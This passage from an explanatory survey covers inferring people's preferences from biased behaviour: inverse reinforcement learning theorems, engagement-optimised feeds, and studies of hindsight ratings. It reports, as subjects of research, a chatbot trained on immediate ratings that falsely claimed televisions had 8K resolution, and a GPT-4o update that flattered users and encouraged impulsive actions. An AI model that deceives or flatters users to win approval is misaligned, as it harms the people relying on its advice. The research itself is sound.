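In a third test, the same person visits a doughnut shop twice and takes the long route to the café once. The learner gives a 59% probability that they prefer the café. A learner that assumes consistent preferences infers that they prefer doughnuts and has to treat the café visit as a mistake.

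### Comparison with human judges

Evans and colleagues checked whether these inferences are reasonable by asking people to explain the same behaviour. In the first experiment, 120 people had already seen evidence that the character preferred the café. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's.

In the second experiment, 71 people wrote their own explanations without knowing anything about the character's tastes or beliefs. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. For each route, the learner and the human judges agreed on the top three of four kinds of explanation. The learner ranked temptation lower here too, because temptation fits the route only if the utilities fall within a narrow range.

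In the third experiment, 54% of 50 people thought that the character with two doughnut visits and one café visit preferred the café. Evans and colleagues compare this share of people with the learner's 59% confidence in the same answer, although the two numbers measure different things. The majority could also be due to chance, since 50 coin tosses give at least 27 heads about a third of the time. Still, if people had only counted visits, nearly all would have chosen the doughnuts.

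These experiments show that the learner reasons somewhat like a human observer. They can't show that it correctly infers what people want, because the characters were invented and had no preferences to check its inferences against. Evans and colleagues call their work a first step and say that later research should use more realistic settings and a better standard than human judgement.

Later work has mostly relied on simulations. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) imagines an AI system driving someone to a vegan restaurant. On the shortest route, the passenger would take the wheel to stop for a doughnut. If the AI system predicts this, it can propose a detour that takes two steps longer. The passenger will accept the detour if avoiding the delay isn't worth the effort of taking over. In simulations,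 the AI system inferred such biases from the person's responses and steered the person towards better decisions.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Evans and colleagues, like several later researchers who model human error, assume that the person's policy never changes. But someone who has wasted two gym memberships may not buy a third. A learner that assumes a fixed type would have to treat this change as noise, when the person has become more sophisticated.

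### What unlimited data would reveal

Even if a learner knows a person's type, discount function and noise level, and sees unlimited behaviour, it cannot uniquely determine their rewards. Skalse and Abate worked out exactly what it can learn in episodic environments, where every course of action ends within a fixed number of steps.

They assume Boltzmann noise, with Q(s, a) now standing for the value of an action as a naive or sophisticated person sees it. They prove that two reward functions produce the same choice probabilities if and only if

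Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

for every state s and action a. The number Φ(s) can be anything, as long as it is the same for all the actions in a state. In the Boltzmann formula, a number added to every action's value cancels out, so choices reveal only the differences between actions. Skalse and Abate also prove that, whatever numbers we pick for Φ, some reward function fits them. We can find it by working backwards from the final states.

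This ambiguity is harmless if the learner only wants to predict what the person will do in the same environment. It matters if the learner wants to know what would be best for them under a different discount function, for example one without the pull of immediate rewards. The gym example shows why:

| | Original rewards | Alternative rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | −1 | 11 |
| Exercising | −16 | −40 |
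| Going home from the gym | 0 | −24 |
| Benefit | 30 | 30 |
| Value of the full plan at the start, with weights 1/(1 + t) | 1 | 1 |
| Exercising minus going home, once at the gym | −1 | −1 |
| Value of the full plan with γ = 0.9 | 8.9 | −0.7 |

The alternative adds 12 to the reward for joining and subtracts 24 from both actions at the gym. The gym is one step away, so its rewards have a weight of one half at the start, and the changes cancel out. A naive, sophisticated or resolute person therefore acts the same way under either set of rewards. With γ = 0.9, the later change has a weight of 0.9, so the changes no longer cancel out. The best policy is then to join and exercise under the original rewards, but to stay at home under the alternative.

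Skalse and Abate prove that such pairs almost always exist. Let f(R, d) be the policy of a person with reward function R and discount function d. If d₁(1) ≠ d₂(1), then for every R₁ there is an R₂ such that

f(R₁, d₁) = f(R₂, d₁) but f(R₁, d₂) ≠ f(R₂, d₂).

This holds in every episodic environment where the person's actions affect their chance of reaching some state before the end. Unless γ = d₁(1), we can also choose R₂ so that the two reward functions have different optimal policies under exponential discounting with γ. If the discount functions first differ at a later step that the person could still reach, the theorem shows only that some environment has the problem.

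### How far the result reaches

Skalse and Abate conclude that inverse reinforcement learning alone may not be enough to capture the preferences of people who discount non-exponentially. But the theorem also applies to an exponential discounter if the learner wants the best policy for a different discount factor γ. The problem comes from changing the discount function, not from inconsistency itself, although inconsistency gives a learner a reason to change it.

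The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the alternative rewards are plausible. Those in the table describe someone who loves signing up and hates leaving the gym without exercising. Suppose we know that going home is worth 0 wherever the person is. Then joining and exercising is the best policy at γ = 0.9 under every reward function that fits the person's behaviour and makes the benefit worth more than about 5.3. This holds for both naive and sophisticated people. A modest assumption about the rewards can therefore be enough to identify the best policy, even if the exact rewards remain unknown.

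The theorem also assumes that the learner knows the discount function. Real learners rarely do, and a wrong guess adds errors like those of the exponential observer. The result leaves open the case of environments that never end, where hyperbolic discounting can give infinite values because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. It also leaves open the exact ambiguity for resolute people, whose policies depend on time while their rewards do not.

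### Estimating the discount function

If the rewards are known, a learner can estimate a person's discount function from the times when they switch actions. At the moment of a switch, the two actions must seem equally good to the person, so Schultheis and colleagues look for the discount function that makes the values as close as possible at every switch. In one of their simulated tasks, a person spends their income at first, then begins to invest as the risk of losing future rewards seems to fall. The method gave estimates close to the true discount function in this task and one other, even with random errors in the switching times. However, the simulated person discounts every reward from a fixed starting date, so they stick to their plan and never give in to temptation.

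*Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making* (Cao, Wu and Xu, 2024) gives conditions under which an automated financial adviser could infer both a client's utilities and their general discount function. The adviser must see the client's complete optimal plan for spending and investing. The rewards are also much more restricted than in the gym example, because utility depends only on how much the client spends and, in plans with an end date, on their final wealth. But the paper's algorithm for estimating preferences from data assumes exponential discounting with an unknown rate. As in the previous study, the client's discount weights depend on the date and not on how far away it is, so the client never reverses a preference.

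In quasi-hyperbolic discounting, β measures present bias and δ measures ordinary discounting. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that, without further assumptions, a sophisticated person's choices provide no information about either number, because for any β and δ, some set of utilities fits the choices perfectly. A Bayesian learner therefore has to rely on its prior or the structure of the task to separate impatience from taste.

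It helps to assume that an action has the same immediate utility in two situations with different future consequences. Any difference in how often the person chooses it must then come from how they value the future. Evans and colleagues' identical doughnut shops work in a similar way, because taste can't explain why Alice ended up at the farther one. When the human judges could assume that the shops differed, some explained her route by saying she liked the farther one better.

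Abbring and colleagues show that, with two such restrictions, usually only a limited number of pairs of β and δ fit the data. These pairs are still hard to tell apart in practice. If β is 0.9 and δ is 0.95, a reward one period away has a weight of 0.855, and a reward two periods away has a weight of 0.81. Swapping β and δ leaves the first weight unchanged and lowers the second only to 0.77. Abbring and colleagues find that ordinary samples give good estimates of the product βδ but poor estimates of β and δ separately.

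The theory has also contained errors. In 2015, Hanming Fang and Yang Wang estimated present bias from women's decisions about mammograms. Abbring and Daljord later showed that the main proof behind Fang and Wang's method was wrong, although the model may still be identifiable.

In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, Tsubota (2021) proves that when sophisticated people face a deadline, β, δ and their utilities can all be recovered from how their choices change over time. The result must rely on some limit on how utilities change from period to period, since otherwise Abbring and colleagues' theorem would apply. Tsubota tested the method in simulations.

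### Evidence that could narrow the gap

A learner can rule out many reward functions by watching the same person in a second environment. Cao and colleagues cite a proof that two suitably different environments can be enough to identify the rewards of a noisy exponential discounter. The idea also works for the hyperbolic discounters at the gym. With a Boltzmann β of 1, a naive person would join 73% of the time under both the original and the alternative rewards. Suppose the gym then introduces a waiting period, so that new members can't exercise until two steps after joining. At the start, the full plan is now worth −1 − 16/3 + 30/4 = 1.17 under the original rewards and 11 − 40/3 + 30/4 = 5.17 under the alternative, so a naive person would join 76% of the time in the first case and 99% in the second.

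Abbring and colleagues suggest looking at commitment choices, in which people restrict their own future options. At the start, a sophisticated person would pay up to 1 for a contract that forced them to exercise, because the full plan is worth 1 to them and they know they won't otherwise carry it out. Neither a naive nor a resolute person would pay anything, because both expect to exercise anyway, though only the resolute person will. Paying for commitment is therefore good evidence of sophisticated present bias, but refusing to pay is ambiguous. Willingness to pay also wouldn't distinguish the two sets of rewards in the table, since the contract is worth the same under both.

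To help with that, a learner could ask the person how unpleasant it is to leave the gym without exercising, which is worth 0 under one set of rewards and −24 under the other. People's answers depend on how someone asks, and their explanations can be unreliable, so the learner should treat the answer as noisy evidence too. But even a rough answer would be enough here, because 0 and −24 are so far apart.

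## Systems trained on people's immediate reactions

Most systems in use can't question people that carefully and learn from their immediate reactions instead. For example, a video app records how long people watch, and a chatbot's developers record which answers people approve of. People might feel differently later. They may keep watching something they would rather have avoided, or approve of advice because they don't yet know how it will turn out.

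### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a website to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest finish it. The guest may love chips, or may wish the host would take the bowl away.

Their model divides a website's user into an impulsive self, which can stand for present bias or mindless scrolling, and a reflective self. The user sees a stream of items, such as posts or videos. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay on the site.

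With each item, the user gives up W, the value of whatever else they could be doing. While the reflective self is interested, an item is worth v on average. After each item, the interest continues with probability q. Once it ends, further items are worth nothing, but the user can't leave until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self.

On average, the interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) items, and the user then sees another p/(1 − p) items before getting away. This gives:

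expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − Wp/(1 − p).

The reflective self foresees all this and doesn't visit if the expected benefit is negative. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the results are:

| Chance that an item tempts the user (p) | Items per session | Benefit per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
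| 0.9 | 0 (the user stops visiting) | 0 |

A website that maximises session length will set p = 5/6, where the user gains nothing. If it makes the content any more tempting, the user quits altogether, as some heavy social media users do. A naive user, like the naive gym member, would keep visiting at p = 0.9, see 14 items each time and lose 4.

Longer sessions can also be a good sign. If p is 0 and better content raises q to 0.875, the session lasts 8 items, as in the third row, but the benefit is 8 instead of 2. The website can't distinguish these cases by session length alone, much as the gym member's actions were consistent with two sets of rewards.

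Tempting content can also be more valuable to people. If v = 2 + 0.8p, for example, the benefit rises from 5 at p = 0 to 6 at p = 0.5, then falls to zero at about p = 0.9, where sessions are longest.

The website in the model goes wrong even though its only goal is to benefit its users, because it treats engagement as a measure of benefit. The model counts only the reflective self's preferences, a choice that a later section examines. It also doesn't estimate how much real browsing people would rather avoid.

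### What Twitter users said they wanted

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared engagement with what people say they want (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). For each of 806 Twitter users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies or time spent on a tweet. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

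The table gives the average difference between the algorithm's tweets and the newest ones, in standard deviations:

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The tweets selected by the algorithm were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents (both +0.24), and readers felt worse about those opponents after reading the tweets (−0.17).

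Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the site when tweets were ranked by engagement than when the newest came first. So the algorithm held people's attention while choosing political tweets they wanted less. But people slightly preferred its choices overall, which suggests that engagement is a poor guide to what they want for some kinds of content and a tolerable one for others.

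The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also rated each tweet right after reading it, so their answers were more deliberate than clicks but just as immediate.

### Rating advice before acting on it

People who rate a chatbot's advice usually haven't followed it yet. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies how this affects training by simulating a chatbot that works as a shopping assistant. The customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot can see which of three products meet it, but the customer can't. Buying nothing is worth 0 to the customer, buying an unsuitable product is worth −1, and buying the cheapest suitable product is worth 1. More expensive suitable products are worth less than 1.

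Liang and colleagues trained some chatbots on ratings given at the end of the conversation and others by hindsight simulation, in which the judge sees a simulated outcome before rating the conversation, such as the customer discovering that the television isn't 8K. A language model played both the customer and the judge and supplied 10,000 training comparisons for each task.

When chatbots were trained on customers' immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the customers' actual benefit fell below zero. One chatbot learned to claim that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When the ratings were made with hindsight, satisfaction and benefit rose together. Training on immediate ratings also reduced the benefit to users when the task was recommending restaurants or advising students on courses, while training on hindsight ratings increased it.

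Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the shopping chatbots, half with each kind:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have no reason to prefer the second chatbot. Hindsight works because the simulated outcome depends on what the customer buys, not on what the chatbot claimed about it, so raising false hopes no longer improves the chatbot's rating.

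This was an easy case for a simulator, since a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. Advice about a career or a marriage is much harder to check. The customers chose badly because they had false information, so the experiment also doesn't test whether hindsight helps when people knowingly give in to temptation.

### The sycophantic version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

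Before the launch, a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it decided to launch based on the users' reactions. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

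OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". This was the company's own early diagnosis, and OpenAI had made several changes at once, so we can't tell how much user ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a similar pattern in over 500,000 user-rated interactions with another chatbot, Anthropic's Claude. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to interactions that could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming that the user was being persecuted or by scripting their romantic messages word for word.

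Approval was below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, which they often regretted. It was above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, probably because they hadn't realised it was false. But we can't tell from the data how the same users would have rated a different answer.

A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers did not solve the problem. When Sharma and colleagues used one to pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to elicit this behaviour, the share of potentially harmful answers barely changed.

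*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer study, which assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot found the conversations more helpful than people with the neutral one did, and felt better afterwards. But over the three weeks they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

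The difference is small, and the researchers had planned this comparison as exploratory, but ratings after each session would have favoured the sycophantic chatbot and missed any such downside. Letting people choose would have done the same. In a separate study, 54.6% of 500 people who tried all three chatbots most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

### What developers do with these signals

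In its first statement, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In its fuller account, it promised to test for sycophancy and said that concerns about a model's behaviour can block a launch even when user tests look good. It didn't explain there how it would measure long-term satisfaction.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta optimised its social chatbots for engagement on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers tried to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, but found these predictions unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even a useful one, so the thumbs-up predictor favoured long answers. It also favoured flattery, because users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people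 exchange thanks and compliments.

Meta now uses these predictions only to help select training examples. Its main reward comes from trained annotators, who compare how engaging responses are. This reward can also mislead. A reward model scored one version of the chatbot above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, but one measure of real engagement fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat reward-model win rates above 65% as a warning.

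These precautions protect the engagement target but don't test whether engagement benefits people. Seven of eight new versions increased engagement in week-long trials, by up to 19.4% on one measure. As in the two-selves model, the increases could come from better conversations or from conversations that are harder to leave.

### Asking people and waiting for outcomes

The most direct remedy is to ask people what they value. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that a short-video platform used questionnaire answers to help rank its videos. In a seven-day trial, watch time and reported satisfaction both rose. These results are encouraging, but a week is too short to support the paper's claim of sustained value to users.

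Few people answer surveys, and ranking content by their answers can have side effects. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by what that person wanted to see, the feed became less angry and less partisan. But it became less partisan almost entirely because the re-ranking dropped tweets from the person's political opponents, and hostility towards those opponents hardly changed. Breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one avoided much of this problem.

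Another option is to measure whether people come back. In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to visit, so return visits are better evidence of benefit than session length. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes how Pinterest trained its recommendations on whether people returned to content later the same day or within a week. In a two-month trial with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited content rose by between 0.95% and 1.42%. But real people also return out of habit, so return visits are still a measure of engagement.

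Feedback that arrives long after an interaction is scarce. According to *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), only about 4% of people who rarely used a platform moved to sustained higher use, the outcome its researchers wanted to predict. A chatbot user might have 100 conversations in a month and give one rating at the end, and that rating can't show which answers helped.

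Detecting small effects also requires a lot of data. Suppose a new version of a chatbot raises the share of users who are satisfied a month later from 50% to 51%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs replies from about 39,000 users of each version. By the time those replies arrive, the developer may have released several more versions.

Developers can instead predict late outcomes from early signals, which *DMRL* (2026) describes as one of two main approaches in advertising research. The other approach corrects for outcomes that haven't happened yet, since a customer who will buy next week looks the same today as one who will never buy.

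Predictions from early signals can fail when the system changes. Suppose a website estimates how session length relates to benefit while it is improving its content, and predicts that an 8-item session has a benefit of 8. If it then switches to more tempting content, a session of the same length might have a benefit of only 2.

*Learning through Discernment* (2026) suggests training AI systems on consequences such as purchases, returns and cancelled bookings. A polite customer may thank a useless shopping assistant but won't buy anything, and a return can reveal a fault that nobody could see at first. The idea is still untested over long periods, and people don't return everything they regret buying.

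Delayed ratings and real outcomes also depend on luck. Good advice sometimes turns out badly, and a user who rates it afterwards may blame the chatbot. A simulator can reduce this problem by showing judges many possible outcomes of the same decision, without waiting for any of them to happen. But the ratings are then only as good as the simulator's predictions, which developers can check only by collecting some real outcomes.

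## Separating what people value from their mistakes

Hindsight ratings work well when everyone agrees that the original choice was a mistake, such as buying a television without the promised 8K resolution. Usually, though, nothing shows whether a choice was a mistake. Someone who drives to work through heavy traffic may enjoy driving, or may wrongly believe that the bus takes longer. An observer sees only the driving, which depends on both what the person values and how they choose.

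Most value learning methods assume a model of how people choose, such as Boltzmann rationality, and then infer people's values from their choices. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could learn without that assumption.

### One policy, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

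Suppose Ana walks to work on dry days and takes the bus on wet days. At least three pairs are compatible with this policy:

| | Rational | Anti-rational | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on dry days (walk, bus) | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Reward on wet days (walk, bus) | 0, 1 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| How she chooses | Takes the action with the highest reward | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Follows a fixed habit, whatever the rewards |

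The anti-rational explanation works for any planner, including one with ordinary human biases. If we define the planner −p by (−p)(R) = p(−R), then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so reversing both the planner and the rewards leaves the behaviour unchanged. The fixed-habit explanation leaves the reward function even less certain, because it is compatible with every possible one.

Watching Ana for longer can't show which of the three explanations is right. Under hyperbolic discounting, observing her in a second environment could help narrow down the rewards, but these three explanations predict the same behavior in every environment. Strictly speaking, asking Ana doesn't help either, because her answer is another action that all three planners can produce.

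*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, points out that if two physical theories always make the same predictions, we can use either one. With Ana's values, the choice matters, because an assistant should help her stay dry if she is rational but help her get wet if she is anti-rational.

Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a proof that, whatever an assistant does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss. Suppose there are two actions and rewards range from −1 to 1. An assistant that takes the wrong action can lose 2 compared with taking the right one. Choosing by coin toss limits the expected loss to 1, and no other policy can guarantee a smaller loss.

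### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Their argument has three steps:

1. A program that describes any compatible pair needs only one more instruction, "apply the planner to the rewards", to produce the policy. The policy is therefore hardly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.
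2. A program that describes the policy needs only a few more lines to produce an absurd pair. It can turn the policy into a fixed habit and set all rewards to zero. Or it can give a reward of 1 to whatever the person does, and add a planner that takes the highest immediate reward.
3. These absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as any compatible pair can be.

Similarly, (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R), because reversing both parts takes very little code.

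Armstrong and Mindermann prove outright that these pairs are compatible with the policy. They prove the claims about simplicity for any "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which short programs can perform the operations above. Some such condition is necessary because someone could invent a language in which the true pair has a one-character description.

They conjecture, with informal arguments but no proof, that the true pair is more complex than the absurd ones. One argument is that an accurate planner has to include many details of people's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. But a complete policy already contains such details, so the conjecture depends more on a second argument, that splitting the policy into values and mistakes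 takes extra information. People's judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, and their judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Finally, nobody has found a simple rule for deriving values from behaviour, despite a long search.

The conjecture matters because explanations that are about equally simple can still differ greatly in probability. A common rule halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program. If reversing the planner and the rewards takes ten extra bits, the rational explanation is about 1,000 times as likely as the anti-rational one. But if the true pair is thousands of bits longer than the fixed habit, the same rule will almost completely rule out the true pair.

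Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the fixed habit still scores well, because it runs about as fast as the policy.

### The assumptions people share

People often agree about when someone has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their result applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions that they didn't get just from observing behaviour and preferring simple explanations. For example, we assume that someone who trips on a kerb didn't want to fall. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and suggest looking for a minimal set to build into AI systems.

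Even a weak assumption can rule out the absurd pairs. Evans and colleagues' learner models Alice only as a naive, sophisticated or consistent planner, which excludes the possibility that she hates both doughnuts and vegetables and is trying to make herself miserable. Harder cases need more specific assumptions, which people may disagree about. For example, two observers who agree that Alice isn't anti-rational can still disagree about whether the doughnut was a mistake.

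We could also look at how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a poker player called Alice has a hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. She calls his bet. Perhaps she wants to win money and has worked out that Bob probably doesn't have those cards. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing, and his confidence has convinced her that he does. Both explanations fit her call, even though they give her opposite rewards. We could tell which is right if we knew whether her decision depended on the odds or on Bob's manner. To learn that from a brain, though, we would first need to know what its signals stand for.

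### When mistakes are informative

Biases can even help an observer infer what a person values, if the observer knows what the biases are. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a driver merging into traffic who cares either a little or a lot about speed. A driver who plans far ahead merges between two cars in both cases. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed tries to overtake by going off the road, which reveals the preference.

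The simulation used four possible reward functions, so an observer who learns nothing should give the true one a probability of 25%. From Chan and colleagues' results, we can calculate the typical probability (the geometric mean) that an observer who knew how far ahead the driver planned would give to the true one:

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Typical probability given to the true reward function |
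|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25% |

They also tested eight kinds of bias and random error in 20 small, randomly generated environments. With enough data, and with each kind at its best setting, choices affected by seven of the eight revealed more about the rewards than perfect choices did. The exception was a distorted view of gains and losses.

If a person always chooses the best action, their choices reveal which action is best but not how much better it is than the others. Both can be inferred from the frequencies of Boltzmann choices, which are noisy but favor actions with higher rewards. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases Boltzmann choices reveal the rewards completely, while perfect choices reveal nothing about them.

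These advantages depend on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues' observer treated other biases as Boltzmann noise, it could reach worse conclusions than if it had ignored the behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person may go to a small reward nearby because they haven't considered a larger one farther away. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will conclude that the two rewards are nearly equal.

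The observer often did better than this by assuming the right kind of bias, even if it got the strength wrong. This supports modelling known biases roughly when precise measurements aren't available. But all the people in these experiments were simulated, because anyone in this field who wants to check an inference about a real person needs to know that person's true reward function. Researchers can't find that function without assuming something about how the person chooses or answers questions.

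### Small errors in the model

No model of human choice is exact, so it matters how quickly conclusions deteriorate as the model gets worse. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies which errors are harmless when data are unlimited. No error is harmless if the learner assumes perfect optimality, but some are if it assumes Boltzmann rationality. If the learner only needs to find the best policy in the same environment, the Boltzmann model works for anyone who is most likely to take the best action in each state and sometimes takes each of the others. If the learner needs to rank all policies correctly, the model can be wrong only about β, which rescales all the rewards equally. None of the standard models guarantees the right answer if the learner is wrong about the discount factor or about how actions affect the world.

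That analysis counted any difference in the ranking as a failure. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures the size of the error, from 0 when two reward functions rank all policies identically to 1 when their rankings are exact opposites. It proves that getting the discount factor even slightly wrong can lead to an error of at least 0.5.

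Suppose a client can deposit $95,000 now and get $100,000 back in a year, but must first attend a meeting that they would pay $5 to avoid. The client's yearly discount factor is 0.95, so the two sums cancel out and the whole deal is worth −$5. An observer correctly infers this total from how often the client accepts such deals, but assumes a discount factor of 0.9499, which is 0.0001 too low. The money then seems to be worth −95,000 + 0.9499 × 100,000 = −$10, so the observer wrongly concludes that the client likes the meeting and values it at +$5.

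With sums of $95 and $100, the same error would change the estimate only from −$5 to −$4.99. Limiting the possible rewards can therefore help, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge, provided the true rewards fall within the limits.

Skalse and Abate also proved that slight errors in the observed policy can nearly reverse the inferred ranking. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the ranking can reverse when the person hardly cares which option they get. When β is 1, for example, someone who values A 0.01 more than B chooses A 50.25% of the time. If the observer's estimate of that rate is half a percentage point too low, B seems better. Their measure of error ignores the size of the rewards, so this reversal counts as the largest possible error.

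Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also prove that a tiny modelling error can be disastrous, but their example requires a person who behaves strangely at exactly the actions the observer happens to record. Under an assumption called strong log-concavity, they prove that

average squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × D.

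Here D measures the difference between the person's actual choice probabilities and those the model predicts from the true rewards, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c is larger when the fit worsens more sharply as the rewards move away from their best-fitting values. The assumption is roughly that raising an option's reward never makes the person less keen on it. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task in which this assumption fails.

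This result is compatible with the investment example. If β is 0.2 per dollar, the client accepts the deal 27% of the time, but a model with the true rewards and the wrong discount factor predicts 5%. A tiny error in the discount factor causes a large error in predicted behaviour, and Hong and colleagues' guarantee depends on behaviour. Their limit on how much a wrong discount factor can affect D grows with the size of the largest reward.

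Hong and colleagues also tested the idea with ten people who played a spacecraft-landing game. The players often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate their combined play, then inferred the location of the landing pad using models of the players that ranged from near-perfect play to the imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the smaller the error. But this was an easy test, because the location was a single number and each better model moved straight towards the players' actual behaviour. In practice, researchers might correct one bias and leave another that it had been cancelling out.

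Skalse and Abate object that the guarantee assumes a unique best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists. They also object that squared error is a poor measure, because doubling every reward can make the error large without changing what the person should do.

### Learning the biases from data

Researchers could avoid choosing a model of human error by learning one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn biases from behaviour across many similar tasks, using a neural network as the planner. One way they ruled out absurd pairs of planner and reward was to start the network close to Boltzmann rationality, then fit it to the behaviour. Learning biases worked only slightly better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. They attributed this partly to the network planning less precisely than an exact algorithm,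 and concluded that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult.

In 2022, Cassidy Laidlaw and Anca Dragan proposed a model with a more specific assumption about errors, that someone who makes an error once is likely to make it again. The Boltzmann model treats each error as independent. In a cooperative cooking game, their model predicted people's actions about as well as models trained on far more human data. But it started from a known reward function, so the result shows that a system can learn people's errors when it is given their goals, not that it can learn both at once.

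### Learning from someone who is still learning

Mistakes can also come from inexperience. Someone new to a film service may watch documentaries for a week before finding out they prefer thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves what an observer can infer in such cases, under two assumptions about the learner.

The weaker assumption is that the person's average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, approaches zero over time. An observer can then do almost as well as the person by predicting that the person's latest choice is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there is only one recurring decision, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than the person's. But the observer can't always learn how the person values the other options. Someone who watches only thrillers may love them or may like all films equally.

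The stronger assumption is that the person chooses by the Boltzmann rule, using reward estimates that become accurate over time. Their less frequent choices then become informative. If they watch 60 thrillers, 30 comedies and 10 documentaries, an observer who knows β can use these proportions to estimate the differences in value between the genres. The person's early experiments distort the observer's estimates, but less so as the record grows. If the person learns fast enough and keeps trying every option, the observer's average error shrinks towards zero.

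These results are mathematical and were not tested in experiments on people. They also apply only to mistakes that experience corrects. Someone who keeps misjudging how much they will enjoy documentaries violates the stronger assumption, and the observer will mistake the error for a preference.

### Teaching people to fit the model

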